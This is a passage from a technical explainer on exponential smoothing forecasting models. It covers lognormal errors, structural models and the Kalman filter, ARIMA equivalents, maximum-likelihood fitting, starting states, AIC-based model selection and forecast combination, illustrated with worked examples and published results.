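A normally distributed relative error below −1 makes sales negative. This requires an error ten standard deviations below zero when σ = 0.1, but it happens in 2.3% of periods when σ = 0.5. The usual interval formulas can also give negative limits even when the model would rarely produce negative values. The next table gives 95% intervals from Akram and colleagues for a level of 100, α = 0.8 and an error variance of 0.1 (σ is about 0.32). The last row is for their modified model, in which the shocks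 δ_t are lognormal.

| Model | h = 1 | h = 5 | h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS(A,N,N), normal | 38 to 162 | −17 to 217 | −61 to 261 |
| ETS(M,N,N), normal | 38 to 162 | −25 to 225 | −88 to 288 |
| Modified model, lognormal | 52 to 175 | 26 to 256 | 14 to 326 |

Besides the lognormal, 1 + ε_t can follow a gamma or an inverse Gaussian distribution, both of which allow only positive values. Svetunkov gave the gamma as the default for multiplicative errors in the adam() function, while R-universe's *Augmented Dynamic Adaptive Model*, a guide to the same function, names the inverse Gaussian. A positive distribution isn't always the best fit. In an example in R-bloggers' *The first draft of “Forecasting and Analytics with ADAM”* (2022), the program compared seven distributions on a series of 132 observations and selected the normal.

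The choice matters little when relative errors are small. Akram and colleagues generated lognormal data with σ up to 0.2 and fitted them as if they were normal, which biased the estimated error variance by at most 1.5%. They thought larger values of σ very unlikely in practice, but R-bloggers' *“smooth” package for R. es() function. Part III. Multiplicative models* describes a series from the M3 forecasting competition with a σ of 0.41. Lognormal 95% intervals contained 13 of the 18 values held back for testing, which is well short of 95% but more than the additive model's intervals contained. On another M3 series, with a σ of 0.025, the two models gave almost the same intervals.

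There is also some evidence that lognormal errors improve point forecasts. Akram and colleagues fitted three level models to weekly sales of 314 items of costume jewellery and compared their one-step forecasts over 25 weeks. The model with normal errors did worst, and the modified lognormal model was marginally the best. They called these results limited.

Positive errors guarantee positive sales only if every component is multiplicative. In ETS(M,A,M) the slope is additive, so a level of 100 with a slope of −2 gives a forecast of zero after 50 periods, whatever the error distribution. For simulations, Akram and colleagues suggest discarding paths that turn negative or replacing negative values with a small positive floor. If paths often turn negative, they regard the model as unsuitable.

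Another remedy is to take logarithms or apply a Box-Cox transformation before fitting an additive model. Beaumont (2014), in *Data transforms with exponential smoothing methods of forecasting*, tested several transformations on M3 data and found that some gave significantly better forecasts for monthly series than no transformation. But a linear trend in logarithms becomes exponential growth in the original units, so a trend of 5% a month more than triples the forecast in two years. Smyl, Bergmeir and colleagues (2023), in *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models*, report that logarithms often made forecasts explode, and that a standard method of choosing the Box-Cox power often did the same on the M3 data.

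Smyl and colleagues also argue that errors usually grow with the level but seldom in proportion to it, as in the quarterly revenue of Amazon Web Services. Their model scales the errors by σμ_t^τ + ξ, where ξ is a minimum size and τ is between 0 and 1. It uses a Student t distribution to allow for occasional large errors. If ξ is negligible and the forecast rises from 100 to 400, the typical error stays the same when τ = 0, doubles when τ = 0.5 and quadruples when τ = 1. The tsets package offers a similar version of ETS(M,A,M), with one power for the level and slope and another for the seasonal factor.

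## One shock or several: structural models, the Kalman filter and ARIMA

In every model so far, one shock per period moves both the observation and the states. Economists more often use structural models, in which the observation and each state have their own independent shocks. Andrew Harvey's 1989 book is the standard reference for them. Over the usual range of α, the structural version of the level model gives the same forecasts as simple exponential smoothing, although its level has a different meaning. When the models include trends or seasonal patterns, the forecasts can differ too.

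### Two versions of the level model

The structural version of ETS(A,N,N), which statisticians call the local level model, is

y_t = ℓ_{t-1} + u_t

ℓ_t = ℓ_{t-1} + η_t

The observation noise u_t has variance σ_u² and affects only period t. The level noise η_t has variance σ_η² and changes the level permanently. In a shop's weekly sales, a one-off visit by a coach party contributes to u_t, and a new housing estate nearby contributes to η_t. The one-shock version replaces η_t with αε_t, so a fixed proportion α of every surprise is permanent and the rest is temporary.

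The ratio q = σ_η²/σ_u² measures how much the level moves compared with the noise around it. At q = 0 the level is constant. If q is very large, almost every change in the series is a change in the level.

The forecaster cannot work out both shocks from a single forecast error, and the earlier estimate of the level may also have been wrong. The level therefore remains uncertain even after the observation arrives, so the forecaster needs a rule for estimating it.

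### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter is that rule. It keeps an estimate of the level and a variance that measures how uncertain the estimate is. When an observation arrives, the filter corrects the estimate by a fraction of the forecast error. This fraction, called the gain, is large when the level is uncertain compared with the observation noise.

Let a_{t-1} be the estimate of ℓ_{t-1} from data up to period t − 1, and let p_{t-1}σ_u² be its variance. Each period has four steps:

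e_t = y_t − a_{t-1}

k_t = p_{t-1}/(p_{t-1} + 1)

a_t = a_{t-1} + k_t e_t

p_t = k_t + q

The forecast error e_t has variance (p_{t-1} + 1)σ_u², because it combines uncertainty about the level with new observation noise. The gain k_t is the share of that variance due to uncertainty about the level. The correction reduces the uncertainty about the old level from p_{t-1} to p_{t-1}/(p_{t-1} + 1), which equals k_t. The level then moves, which adds q to the uncertainty.

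The third step is the error-correction form of exponential smoothing, except that the gain changes over time. The next table shows the gain when the forecaster starts with no knowledge of the level.

| Observation | q = 0 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.129 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.530 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.339 | 0.397 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.212 | 0.321 | 0.618 |
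| 10 | 0.100 | 0.126 | 0.301 | 0.618 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.099 | 0.300 | 0.618 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.095 | 0.300 | 0.618 |

When q = 0, the gain is 1/t and the estimate is the average of all observations. When q is positive, the gain settles to a constant, more slowly for smaller q. The high early gains also remove the distortion from an arbitrary starting value that worried Zehna, because the first observation replaces that value entirely.

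Once the gain has settled at k, the second and fourth steps become k = p/(p + 1) and p = k + q. The first gives p = k/(1 − k), so q = k/(1 − k) − k. Writing α for the settled gain,

q = α²/(1 − α)

Solving for α gives

α = ½[√(q² + 4q) − q]

Simple exponential smoothing is the Kalman filter for the local level model once the gain has settled, a result Gardner attributes to Harvey's 1984 work. When the model's two variances are equal, q = 1 and α = 0.618.

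Minimize Regret's *Failure Modes of State Space Models* illustrates the link by simulating 80 observations from the structural model, with a standard deviation of 1 for both shocks, and fitting the one-shock model to them. The estimates were 0.618 for α and 1.62 for the standard deviation of the innovations. Both agree with theory, which gives an innovation variance of σ_u²/(1 − α). According to the post, the random seed was lucky and other samples would agree less closely.

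### Why the filter becomes smoothing when there is one shock

The filter also works for one-shock models, where it simplifies. Let V_{t-1} be the variance matrix of the forecaster's uncertainty about the states x_{t-1}. For the general one-shock model, the variance v_t of the forecast error, the gain vector k_t and the new uncertainty are

v_t = w′V_{t-1}w + σ²

k_t = (F V_{t-1} w + g σ²)/v_t

V_t = F V_{t-1} F′ + σ² g g′ − v_t k_t k_t′

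If the forecaster knows the starting states, V_0 is zero. Then v_1 = σ² and k_1 = g, and the two remaining terms in the last line cancel, so V_1 is also zero. The same happens in every later period, so the gain is always g and the filter is the ordinary smoothing recursion.

If the starting level is uncertain, the uncertainty fades. In ETS(A,N,N), with P_t as the variance of the level divided by σ², the equations reduce to

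P_t = (1 − α)² P_{t-1}/(1 + P_{t-1})

With α = 0.3 and σ = 10, an initial standard deviation of 20 falls to about 1 after five observations and continues towards zero. In the matching structural model, it settles at 5.5 because new level noise arrives every period and the observations never fully reveal it. *Conventional State Space Models*, a chapter of the 2008 book by Hyndman and colleagues, reports this contrast between the two types of model in general.

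The two models still give the same forecasts. The matching structural model has σ_u² = (1 − α)σ² = 70 and σ_η² = α²σ² = 9. Its one-step forecast variance is 100, of which 30 comes from uncertainty about the level and 70 from observation noise. The one-shock model's variance is also 100, all from the next shock. Each further period adds 9 in both models, so their prediction intervals are identical at every horizon.

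### Equivalent ARIMA models

Taking differences removes the level from both models and leaves only shocks. Write Δy_t for y_t − y_{t-1}. For the one-shock model, as before,

Δy_t = ε_t − (1 − α) ε_{t-1}

This is an ARIMA(0,1,1) model. The three numbers mean that it uses no past values of the differenced series, one round of differencing and one past shock. For the structural model,

Δy_t = η_{t-1} + u_t − u_{t-1}

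In both cases, only neighbouring differences are correlated. Their variances and covariances are as follows.

| | Structural | One shock |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of Δy_t | σ_η² + 2σ_u² | [1 + (1 − α)²]σ² |
| Covariance of Δy_t and Δy_{t-1} | −σ_u² | −(1 − α)σ² |

Equating the second row gives σ_u² = (1 − α)σ². Substituting this into the first row gives σ_η² = α²σ², so again q = σ_η²/σ_u² = α²/(1 − α). The distribution of normal variables depends only on their means, variances and covariances, so the differences from the two models are statistically indistinguishable.

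The same substitution works for the larger models. With Δ² for two rounds of differencing, the other equivalents without seasons are:

- **ETS(A,A,N)** is ARIMA(0,2,2): Δ²y_t = ε_t − (2 − α − β) ε_{t-1} + (1 − α) ε_{t-2}
- **ETS(A,Ad,N)** is ARIMA(1,1,2): Δy_t − φΔy_{t-1} = ε_t − (1 + φ − α − φβ) ε_{t-1} + φ(1 − α) ε_{t-2}

Setting φ = 0 in the damped model gives ARIMA(0,1,1). Setting α = 1 removes the last moving-average term and gives ARIMA(1,1,1), and setting β = 1 as well gives ARIMA(1,1,0). Gardner counts at least six ARIMA models within the damped trend method.

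The additive Holt-Winters model also has an ARIMA equivalent, but it is unwieldy. After one ordinary and one seasonal difference, a monthly series depends on the current shock and the previous 13, with α, β and γ determining all 13 coefficients. Gardner thought people were unlikely to find most of the seasonal equivalents by inspecting correlations, the usual method.

Of the 18 models in the ETS classification, only the six linear models with additive errors have ARIMA equivalents. The other 12 have none because they have multiplicative errors, multiplicative seasonality or both. Multiplicative errors, for example, have a variance that changes with the forecast, whereas ARIMA shocks have a constant variance. Conversely, all six linear models require differencing, so an ARIMA model for a series that returns to a fixed mean has no ETS equivalent.

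### What independent shocks exclude

*Conventional State Space Models* shows that, for linear models with normal shocks, a model with one source of randomness is more flexible than a model with several. A sum of independent moving averages of shocks behaves like a moving average of a single shock, so every structural model has an ARIMA equivalent. Every ARIMA model can take a one-shock form, but some ARIMA models have no structural form with independent shocks. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, likewise notes that the general model can be rewritten in the one-shock form, although that form looks like a restricted case.

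The level model is the simplest example. The structural version requires σ_u² = (1 − α)σ², which would be negative for α above 1, so it can only describe series whose successive changes have a correlation between −0.5 and 0. The stable one-shock model covers correlations from −0.5 to 0.5. Pedregal and colleagues point out that one-shock models generally also have several-shock equivalents. When α is above 1, however, the shocks in the equivalent model must be correlated.

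The restriction is tighter for trends. Matching the covariances of Δ²y_t in the same way gives a level-noise variance of [α² − β(2 − α)]σ² and a slope-noise variance of β²σ². The first cannot be negative, so

β ≤ α²/(2 − α)

With α = 0.3, the structural trend model allows β up to only 0.053, whereas the usual smoothing limits allow up to 0.3. With α = 0.1, the structural model's limit is 0.005. The structural model cannot represent a series whose slope changes quickly while its level is otherwise steady.

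The standard seasonal models do not match. *Conventional State Space Models* compared the additive Holt-Winters model with a structural version that has separate shocks for level, slope and season. Equating their covariances gives more equations than unknowns, with no solution unless the seasonal shocks have zero variance. The structural model can still be written with one shock, but this requires a more general vector g than the one containing only α, β and γ. For these seasonal models, the choice between the two types of model can change the forecasts.

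### The dispute over the one-shock form

*Lead Time Demand for Simple Exponential Smoothing* (Snyder, Koehler and Ord, 1998) used the one-shock level model to correct the usual underestimate of the spread of total demand. Johnston criticized the published version in 2000, mainly arguing, according to Gardner, that the one-shock form is only an estimation procedure rather than a model. Snyder and colleagues replied that the one-shock and several-shock forms are both special cases of a more general state space model.

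In that general model, the observation noise and the level noise can have any correlation. Structural models set the correlation to 0, and one-shock models make it perfect. For the level model, the data cannot determine the correlation, because the differenced series has only two quantities to estimate from, a variance and a covariance, while the general model has three unknowns, two variances and a correlation. The analyst must therefore fix one of the unknowns by convention.

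This is a good answer to the charge that the one-shock form is not a model, since that form assigns probabilities to data and can generate artificial series. Johnston's criticism is stronger as a point about what the level means. In the one-shock model with a known start, the level is an exact function of past observations, the same number that the forecaster calculates, so even a clerk's typing error moves the "true" level by α times the size of the error. It is hard to regard such a number as an independent quantity that sales measure imperfectly.

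Separate shocks give a clearer account of such errors, and they allow later data to improve estimates of earlier levels. This is called smoothing, in a different sense from exponential smoothing. In a long series, the best estimate of a past level in the structural model is a symmetric weighted average of the observations on both sides:

[α/(2 − α)] × (1 − α)^{|j|}

is the weight on an observation j periods from the one that measures the level. With α = 0.3 the weights are 0.176 in the centre, 0.124 one period away on either side and 0.086 two periods away. With σ = 10, the standard deviation of the error in the level is 5.5 before the observation that measures it arrives, 4.6 just afterwards and 3.5 once many later observations are available. An economist who wants to know when a downturn began can benefit from this revision. In the one-shock model there is nothing to revise, because later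 data contain no further information about a level that is already known.

*Conventional State Space Models* replies that users of the one-shock model can still smooth the series with the symmetric weights, provided they do not treat the result as an estimate of the model's own level. This produces a smooth curve, but anyone who wants an estimate of an underlying level, with a margin of error, still has reason to prefer the structural model.

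Ord, Snyder and colleagues (2005), in *Time Series Forecasting*, argue for one shock mainly because it is simpler. The link to ARIMA is more direct, since the coefficients in the equations above are linear in α and β, whereas structural variances enter through quadratic equations. Structural models also depend on a choice of timing. If the observation uses this period's level instead of last period's and the shocks stay independent, the forecasts are the same but the values for the level may differ. Above all, the one-shock form extends to multiplicative seasonality. Gardner reports that researchers had found no several-shock model corresponding to Winters' ratio method. A nonlinear structural model also has no simple likelihood, because the unobserved shocks have to be averaged out, usually by simulation.

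Snyder (2005), in *A pedants approach to exponential smoothing*, went further and called the one-shock approach a better framework for forecasting than ARIMA or structural models. Gardner and McKenzie also advocate exponential smoothing, but in *Why the damped trend works* they prefer models whose coefficients vary randomly over time, because they find them more realistic. They still accept that the one-shock model justifies the damped trend method.

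*Time Series Using Exponential Smoothing Cells* (2017) raises the further objection that each error in a one-shock model affects all later errors, so one outlier can distort the starting states and smoothing parameters for the whole series. In an example from Minimize Regret, adding 100 to one of 80 observations reduced the fitted α from 0.618 to 0.0001. The low α avoids the second large error that a forecast following the latest observation would make one period after the outlier. Raising all observations from the 55th onwards by 25 instead increased α to 0.76.

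According to the post, its conclusions also hold for structural models. So if the shocks are normal, outliers give no reason to prefer either form. The structural form handles outliers better only if the forecaster gives the observation noise a heavy-tailed distribution. The filter then attributes an extreme value mostly to noise, and the level changes little. In the one-shock model with α = 0.3, an isolated error of 100 raises the level by 30, whatever the distribution of the shocks.

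### Forecasts from the basic structural model

The main structural rival to additive Holt-Winters is Harvey's basic structural model:

y_t = ℓ_t + s_t + u_t

ℓ_t = ℓ_{t-1} + b_{t-1} + η_t

b_t = b_{t-1} + ζ_t

s_t = −(s_{t-1} + … + s_{t-m+1}) + ω_t

The four shocks are independent. The last equation makes any m consecutive seasonal effects sum to ω_t, which has mean zero. This prevents a constant from drifting between level and season, as it does in the standard Holt-Winters model. Hyndman, Akram and Archibald showed that this model covers a much smaller range of behaviour than normalised Holt-Winters, especially when the seasonal pattern changes quickly.

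They tested the consequences on the eight series with changing seasonal patterns mentioned earlier. They took logarithms, held back the last four years, fitted both models to the rest by maximum likelihood and compared the forecasts' root mean squared errors.

| Series | Holt-Winters | Basic structural | Reduction with Holt-Winters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian electricity production | 0.325 | 0.552 | 41% |
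| Australian sparkling wine | 1.465 | 1.744 | 16% |
| Australian fortified wine | 0.164 | 0.183 | 10% |
| Australian construction permits | 0.950 | 0.992 | 4% |
| Turkish construction permits | 0.247 | 1.806 | 86% |
| German intermediate goods | 0.306 | 0.394 | 22% |
| Irish car registrations | 1.243 | 1.660 | 25% |
| UK car registrations | 0.269 | 0.293 | 8% |

Holt-Winters had the lower error every time. The fitted structural models also changed their seasonal patterns more slowly. Their estimates on the scale of γ ranged from 0.04 to 0.57 and were lower than the Holt-Winters estimates for all eight series. In plots of the forecasts for electricity and Turkish permits, the structural model reacted too little to recent changes in the seasonal pattern.

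The ratios are more trustworthy than the error sizes. An error of 1.47 in logarithms would mean forecasts of sparkling wine sales were typically off by a factor of more than four, which seems too large. The article does not explain the scale of the errors.

Hyndman, Akram and Archibald then simulated 1,000 monthly series of 500 observations from each of the two models, Holt-Winters and the basic structural model. On the Holt-Winters data, Holt-Winters had an error of 5.73 and the basic structural model had an error of 6.39. Holt-Winters had the lower error even on data from the basic structural model, 0.227 against 0.258.

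They called the last result surprising and took it as evidence that Holt-Winters can closely mimic the structural model. That could explain a tie but not a 12% advantage, because no method can have a lower expected squared error than the model that generated the data if that model's parameters are known. The advantage must come from chance or from how the structural model was fitted, and with 500 observations per series, ordinary estimation error should be small. The fitting program may have failed to find good values for the structural variances. If so, the same problem could have affected the comparison on real data.

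The choice of series also limits the result. Holt-Winters' advantage in flexibility is greatest when seasonal patterns change, as they did in all eight series, and the forecasts for each series came from only one origin. The article warns against generalizing from these examples.

Later studies of trend models without this seasonal difference suggest the opposite. *Bayesian forecasting with the structural damped trend model* (2021) found that the version with several shocks forecast better than the one-shock version on series from the M3 competition and on data from the Bank for International Settlements. Its Bayesian estimates, which combine the data with prior distributions for the parameters, also beat conventional estimates of the same structural model, so accuracy depends on the fitting method as well as the number of shocks. NEOMA Business School, summarising a 2020 article by Sbrana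 and Silvestrini on macroeconomic series from almost 50 economies, says more cautiously that a structural damped trend "might outperform" the standard approach.

These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. Assuming independent shocks keeps α at or below 1 and β low, which could protect forecasts when fitting a short or noisy series would otherwise give smoothing parameters that are too large. The same kind of restriction harms forecasts when a seasonal pattern changes quickly.

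## Fitting the models and choosing among them

To forecast with an ETS model, the forecaster needs values for the smoothing parameters, the starting states and the shock variance σ². The usual method, maximum likelihood, looks for the values that make the observed series most probable. In a one-shock model, the ordinary smoothing recursion does most of the work:

1. Guess the starting states x_0 and the smoothing parameters.
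2. Run the recursion through the data, using each one-step error to update the states.
3. Compute the likelihood from the errors.
4. Change the guesses in a direction that raises the likelihood, and return to step 2.

The program stops when no small change raises the likelihood any further.

### The likelihood

For any choice of x_0 and the parameters, the recursion gives a forecast μ_t for each period. Under an additive-error model, y_t is then normal with mean μ_t and variance σ². The likelihood is the product of these n normal densities, because each already takes the past into account. Programs usually minimise −2 times its logarithm:

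−2 log L = n log(2πσ²) + S/σ²

where S = ε_1² + … + ε_n² is the sum of squared errors. For given errors, the best value of σ² is S/n. Substituting it removes σ² from the search, which statisticians call concentrating it out:

−2 log L = n log S + n[1 + log(2π/n)]

The second term depends only on the number of observations. With additive errors, maximum likelihood therefore amounts to least squares.

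With multiplicative errors, ε_t is a relative error and y_t has a standard deviation of μ_tσ. A larger forecast spreads the same probability over a wider range of values, which lowers the density. For positive forecasts, this adds a term:

−2 log L = n log S + 2(log μ_1 + … + log μ_n) + n[1 + log(2π/n)]

Minimising the squared relative errors alone would favour forecasts that are too high, because dividing an error by a larger forecast makes it smaller. Suppose a model makes the same forecast for two observations, 50 and 150. The sum of squared relative errors is smallest when the forecast is 125, but with the extra term the best forecast is 100, the average of the two observations.

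A Box-Cox transformation needs a similar correction. When tsmodels' program estimates the power λ, it adds (λ − 1)(log y_1 + … + log y_n) to the log-likelihood. Otherwise, a power that merely squeezed the data together would seem to improve the fit.

The search must also keep the parameters within limits. R's ets() function restricts φ to between 0.8 and 0.98 to avoid numerical difficulties. The older tbats program gives an infinite penalty to parameters that break the stability condition, and tsmodels warns that this jump can stop the search from converging. Its own program supplies the condition and its derivatives to the search algorithm, which can then follow the boundary.

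### Starting states

In the linear models, regression gives the best starting states for any set of smoothing parameters. The starting states contribute w′D^{t−1}x_0 to the forecast for period t, where D is the discount matrix. To find them, the forecaster can set the starting states to zero, run the recursion, and regress the resulting errors on the multipliers w′D^{t−1}. For ETS(A,N,N) with α = 0.3, the multiplier is 0.7^{t−1}.

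| Period | Observation | Error when the level starts at zero | Multiplier on ℓ_0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110.0 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 98 | 65.0 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 104 | 51.5 | 0.490 |
| 4 | 109 | 41.1 | 0.343 |
| 5 | 103 | 22.7 | 0.240 |

The regression gives ℓ_0 = 105.1, with a sum of squared errors of 129. Starting at 100 instead gives 178. The tsmodels program normally runs this regression once, using initial guesses for the smoothing parameters, and then holds the starting states fixed. R's ets() revises them throughout the search.

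Starting states matter most when the series is short or the smoothing parameters are low. Seasonal models have many starting states to estimate. A monthly model with a trend has a level, a slope and 11 free seasonal effects, since the twelve effects sum to zero. Three years of data provide only three observations for each month. *Pure Shrinkage Estimator for Exponential Smoothing Models* cites several studies in which shrinking seasonal estimates improved forecasts.

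Backcasting avoids a search over the starting states by running the recursion backwards from the last observation to the first and using the states it reaches as the starting states. Open Forecasting's *smooth v4.3.0 in R* (2025), a post about Svetunkov's program, announced that backcasting had replaced optimisation as the default. The post compares the accuracy of the methods on series from the M1, M3 and tourism forecasting competitions, using the root mean squared scaled error, which divides forecast errors by the typical size of past changes in the series.

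| Program and starting states | Mean scaled error | Median scaled error | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| adam(), backcast | 1.921 | 1.175 | 0.22 |
| adam(), optimised | 1.937 | 1.190 | 0.43 |
| adam(), backcast and then optimised | 1.951 | 1.179 | 0.58 |
| ets() | 1.970 | 1.181 | 0.39 |

The clearer benefit of backcasting is the time it saves. Open Forecasting attributes its accuracy advantage to less overfitting, but a test of the methods' average ranks found no significant difference among these four. The post also claims that backcasting was more accurate on all measures, but its mean cumulative error, which measures bias, was 0.47, compared with 0.30 for optimisation.

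Backcasting has a weakness when α is close to zero, because the backward run then barely changes the level from its initial guess. R-bloggers' *smooth v4.4.0* (2026) describes an optional correction that is due to become the default in the next version.

Older evidence suggests that the choice of starting states seldom matters much, except with an undamped trend. In *Exponential smoothing: The effect of initial values and loss functions*, Makridakis and Hibon (1991) used the 1,001 yearly, quarterly and monthly series of the 1982 M1 competition. They removed any seasonal pattern, applied three smoothing methods and compared up to seven ways of setting the starting values. They measured accuracy by the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average size of the error as a percentage of the actual value.

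With least-squares fitting, the MAPE ranged only from 16.9 to 17.0 across starting values for simple smoothing, and from 17.0 to 17.3 for the damped trend. For Holt's method it ranged from 18.7 to 22.8, with large differences only beyond six periods ahead. Setting both the level and the slope to zero worked best, and taking them from the first few observations worked worst. Starting at zero produces large early errors that quickly move the states towards the data. A slope taken from one or two early changes is very noisy, and any of its error that remains at the forecast origin has a larger effect at longer horizons.

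### Other fitting criteria

Programs can also fit the smoothing parameters by criteria other than likelihood. The options in the R package fable, documented in *Exponential smoothing state space model*, include the mean absolute error and the average squared error over the first few horizons. Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026), in *The Simulacrum*, compared several criteria on the M1 series.

| Fitting method | MAPE |
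|---|---|
| Neural estimator | 17.33 |
| Squared error, one to three steps ahead | 17.63 |
| Squared error, one step ahead | 17.73 |
| Residual variance | 18.49 |
| Maximum likelihood | 18.55 |
| Absolute percentage error | 19.08 |

The neural estimator is a neural network trained on artificial series from additive exponential smoothing models with randomly chosen parameters. It forecasts a new series up to 18 periods ahead without first estimating parameters or selecting a model.

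The other five results come from the paper in which Hyndman and colleagues introduced automatic selection. The neural estimator covers only additive models, whereas the older results also include multiplicative ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of estimation. Montero-Manso and Scharth also dropped two observations because division by zero made the percentage error unstable. The neural estimator leads the next method by only 0.3 points, so these differences could matter.

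The gap of 0.8 points between maximum likelihood and one-step squared error must come from the multiplicative-error models or from series for which different models were selected, because the two criteria are identical for additive errors.

Makridakis and Hibon also varied the fitting criterion, using five alternatives on the same M1 series. Across all 25 combinations of criterion and starting values, the MAPE of simple smoothing stayed between 16.7 and 17.1, below every figure in the table above. The comparison is not strict, because the studies handled seasonality differently and may have averaged over horizons differently, but the choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the fitting criterion. The criterion did matter a great deal for Holt's method, where minimising the median error instead of the squared error raised the MAPE by 2 to 10 points, depending on the starting values.

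Fitting to errors several steps ahead favours low smoothing parameters. In ETS(A,N,N), the forecast variances at one, two and three steps are σ², σ²(1 + α²) and σ²(1 + 2α²), which average σ²(1 + α²). A higher α therefore improves the fit only if it reduces the one-step variance σ² by enough to offset the factor 1 + α². R-bloggers' *Multi-step Estimators and Shrinkage Effect in Time Series Models* describes how this shrinks the parameters towards zero, more strongly at longer horizons. The shrinkage makes forecasts more conservative, which may explain the slightly better M1 result.

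### How much a short series reveals

The smoothing parameters of real series are unknown, so Montero-Manso and Scharth also tested the estimators on simulated data. They generated a million series of 16 observations from ETS(A,N,N), drawing α uniformly between 0 and 1 and both the starting level and the shocks from a standard normal distribution. They compared maximum likelihood with three neural estimators and with a Bayesian method that assumed the same uniform distribution for α. The Bayesian method was slow, so they ran it on only 70,000 series.

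| Estimator of α | Mean squared error | Squared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.093 | 0.014 |
| Neural, trained for accuracy | 0.037 | 0.013 |
| Neural, trained for low bias | 0.053 | 0.001 |
| Neural, trained to limit the worst average error | 0.038 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian | 0.039 | 0.019 |

Maximum likelihood tended to estimate α too low and did well only when the true α was near zero. Its mean squared error was higher than that of the neural estimator trained for accuracy, mostly because its estimates varied more from sample to sample. The two had almost the same squared bias, and subtracting this from mean squared error leaves a variance of 0.079 for maximum likelihood and 0.024 for the neural estimator.

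Always guessing α = 0.5, regardless of the data, would give a mean squared error of 1/12, or 0.083, which is lower than maximum likelihood's. Sixteen observations contain very little information about α, and the other estimators benefit a lot from using the range and distribution of its possible values. The Bayesian method used the same prior information and did almost as well as the best neural estimator, so the gain comes more from that information than from the neural network.

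The free starting level probably contributes to the low estimates. With α = 0, the starting level is a constant that the program can fit to all the data, while with a higher α it affects only the first few errors. In the five-observation example, α = 0 with a starting level of 104.8 gives a sum of squared errors of 95, compared with 129 for the best start at α = 0.3. α = 0 would have this advantage even if the true α were 0.3.

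For the quarterly Holt-Winters model, with series of 11 to 64 observations, the mean squared errors for α, β* and γ were 0.060, 0.162 and 0.134 under maximum likelihood. The neural estimator trained for accuracy had errors of 0.020, 0.043 and 0.026. Always guessing 0.5 would again be more accurate than maximum likelihood for the trend and seasonal parameters, β* and γ.

The neural estimator also had lower forecast errors at every horizon from one to eight periods. The gap shrank as the series lengthened, and for simple smoothing the two methods reached the same squared error well before the longest series in the test. In separate tests on series of 16, 32 and 64 observations, the network needed more training examples to beat maximum likelihood on the longer series.

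These conditions favoured the neural estimator because the test series came from the same distribution as its training data. Real series may have outliers or smoothing parameters concentrated near zero, where maximum likelihood does well. Low estimates of α also cannot fully explain the M1 results, since the multistep criterion gives even lower estimates than maximum likelihood but had a smaller error on the M1 data.

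### Penalties for extra parameters

Adding a slope or seasonal effects nearly always improves the fit to past data, even if the new component captures only noise. A forecaster could compare models on data held back from fitting, but a short series leaves too few forecast errors for a reliable choice. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) instead adds a penalty for each estimated quantity:

AIC = −2 log L + 2k

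Here k counts the smoothing parameters, the free starting states and σ². The model with the lowest AIC wins. A corrected version, AICc, increases the penalty when k is large compared with the number of observations n:

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

*7.6 Estimation and model selection*, from the second edition of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's online textbook, fits ETS(M,A,M) to 44 quarters of international tourist nights in Australia. The model has three smoothing parameters, a starting level, a starting slope, three free seasonal factors and σ², so k = 9. The AIC is 225, and adding the correction of 2 × 9 × 10/34 = 5.3 gives the AICc of 230 in the program's output. The formula printed in that section omits the factor 2 and would give 228. Some descriptions leave σ² out of k, which lowers every model's AIC by 2. This doesn't affect the ranking by AIC, but it can change the ranking by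 AICc.

The penalty can be very large for short seasonal series. The next table compares ETS(A,N,N) (k = 3) with ETS(A,A,A) for monthly data (k = 17).

| | 36 months | 120 months |
|---|---|---|
| AICc penalty for ETS(A,N,N) | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| AICc penalty for ETS(A,A,A) | 68.0 | 40.0 |
| Reduction in S needed to choose ETS(A,A,A) | 82% | 25% |

With three years of data, the seasonal trend model is selected only if it removes more than four fifths of the squared error. A moderate seasonal pattern would not reduce the error that much, even if it were real.

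Information criteria can also choose between additive and multiplicative errors, because the two versions have different likelihoods even when their point forecasts agree.

### Automatic selection

*Automatic time series forecasting*, a presentation from a 2006 conference of R users, describes the standard procedure, which is to fit every suitable model, optimising the parameters and starting values of each, and keep the one with the lowest AIC. This makes it practical to forecast thousands of products without a statistician examining each series.

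By default, R's ets() chooses the model with the lowest AICc. It excludes multiplicative trends and the three models that combine additive errors with multiplicative seasonality, which leaves 15 candidates for seasonal data and six for non-seasonal data. If any value is zero or negative, it also excludes every model with multiplicative errors, which leaves only additive models, six for seasonal data and three for non-seasonal data.

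Svetunkov's es() function can choose from all 30 models but avoids fitting most of them. It starts with ETS(A,N,N) and tests whether additive seasonality lowers the criterion. If so, it tries multiplicative seasonality with multiplicative errors. It then tests for a trend and fits the remaining models that are consistent with the results. For a non-seasonal series, this reduces the candidates from 30 to 10.

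The two programs can therefore select different models for the same series. For a well-known series of monthly airline passengers, es() chose ETS(A,M,M), one of the models with infinite forecast variance that ets() excludes by default. The criterion measures fit to past data, so a low value does not guarantee well-behaved forecasts.

AICc also tends to select a trend for series that have none, at least in the simulations by Montero-Manso and Scharth. They generated 128,000 series from additive models, half of them with a trend. Maximum likelihood followed by AICc chose a trend for about 23% of the trendless series, compared with 2% for a neural network trained to identify the correct model. The network missed more of the real trends, about 7% compared with 4% for AICc. It identified the seasonal period correctly in 97.8% of cases, compared with 94.5% for AICc. Both methods improved with longer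 series.

The network was again tested on the same kind of series it had trained on. A method can also pick the wrong model and still forecast well, since an unneeded trend with a slope near zero does little harm except at long horizons.

### Combining models

When several models have similar AIC values, a forecaster can average their forecasts instead of selecting one model. A common rule weights each model in proportion to exp(−Δ/2), where Δ is its AIC minus the lowest AIC. In the earlier example, the level model forecast 100 for twelve periods ahead and the trend model forecast 124. If the trend model's AIC is higher by 1, the level model gets a weight of 0.62 and the trend model 0.38, so the combined forecast is 109. The combined distribution has a standard deviation of 21.4, compared with 22.5 under equal weights.

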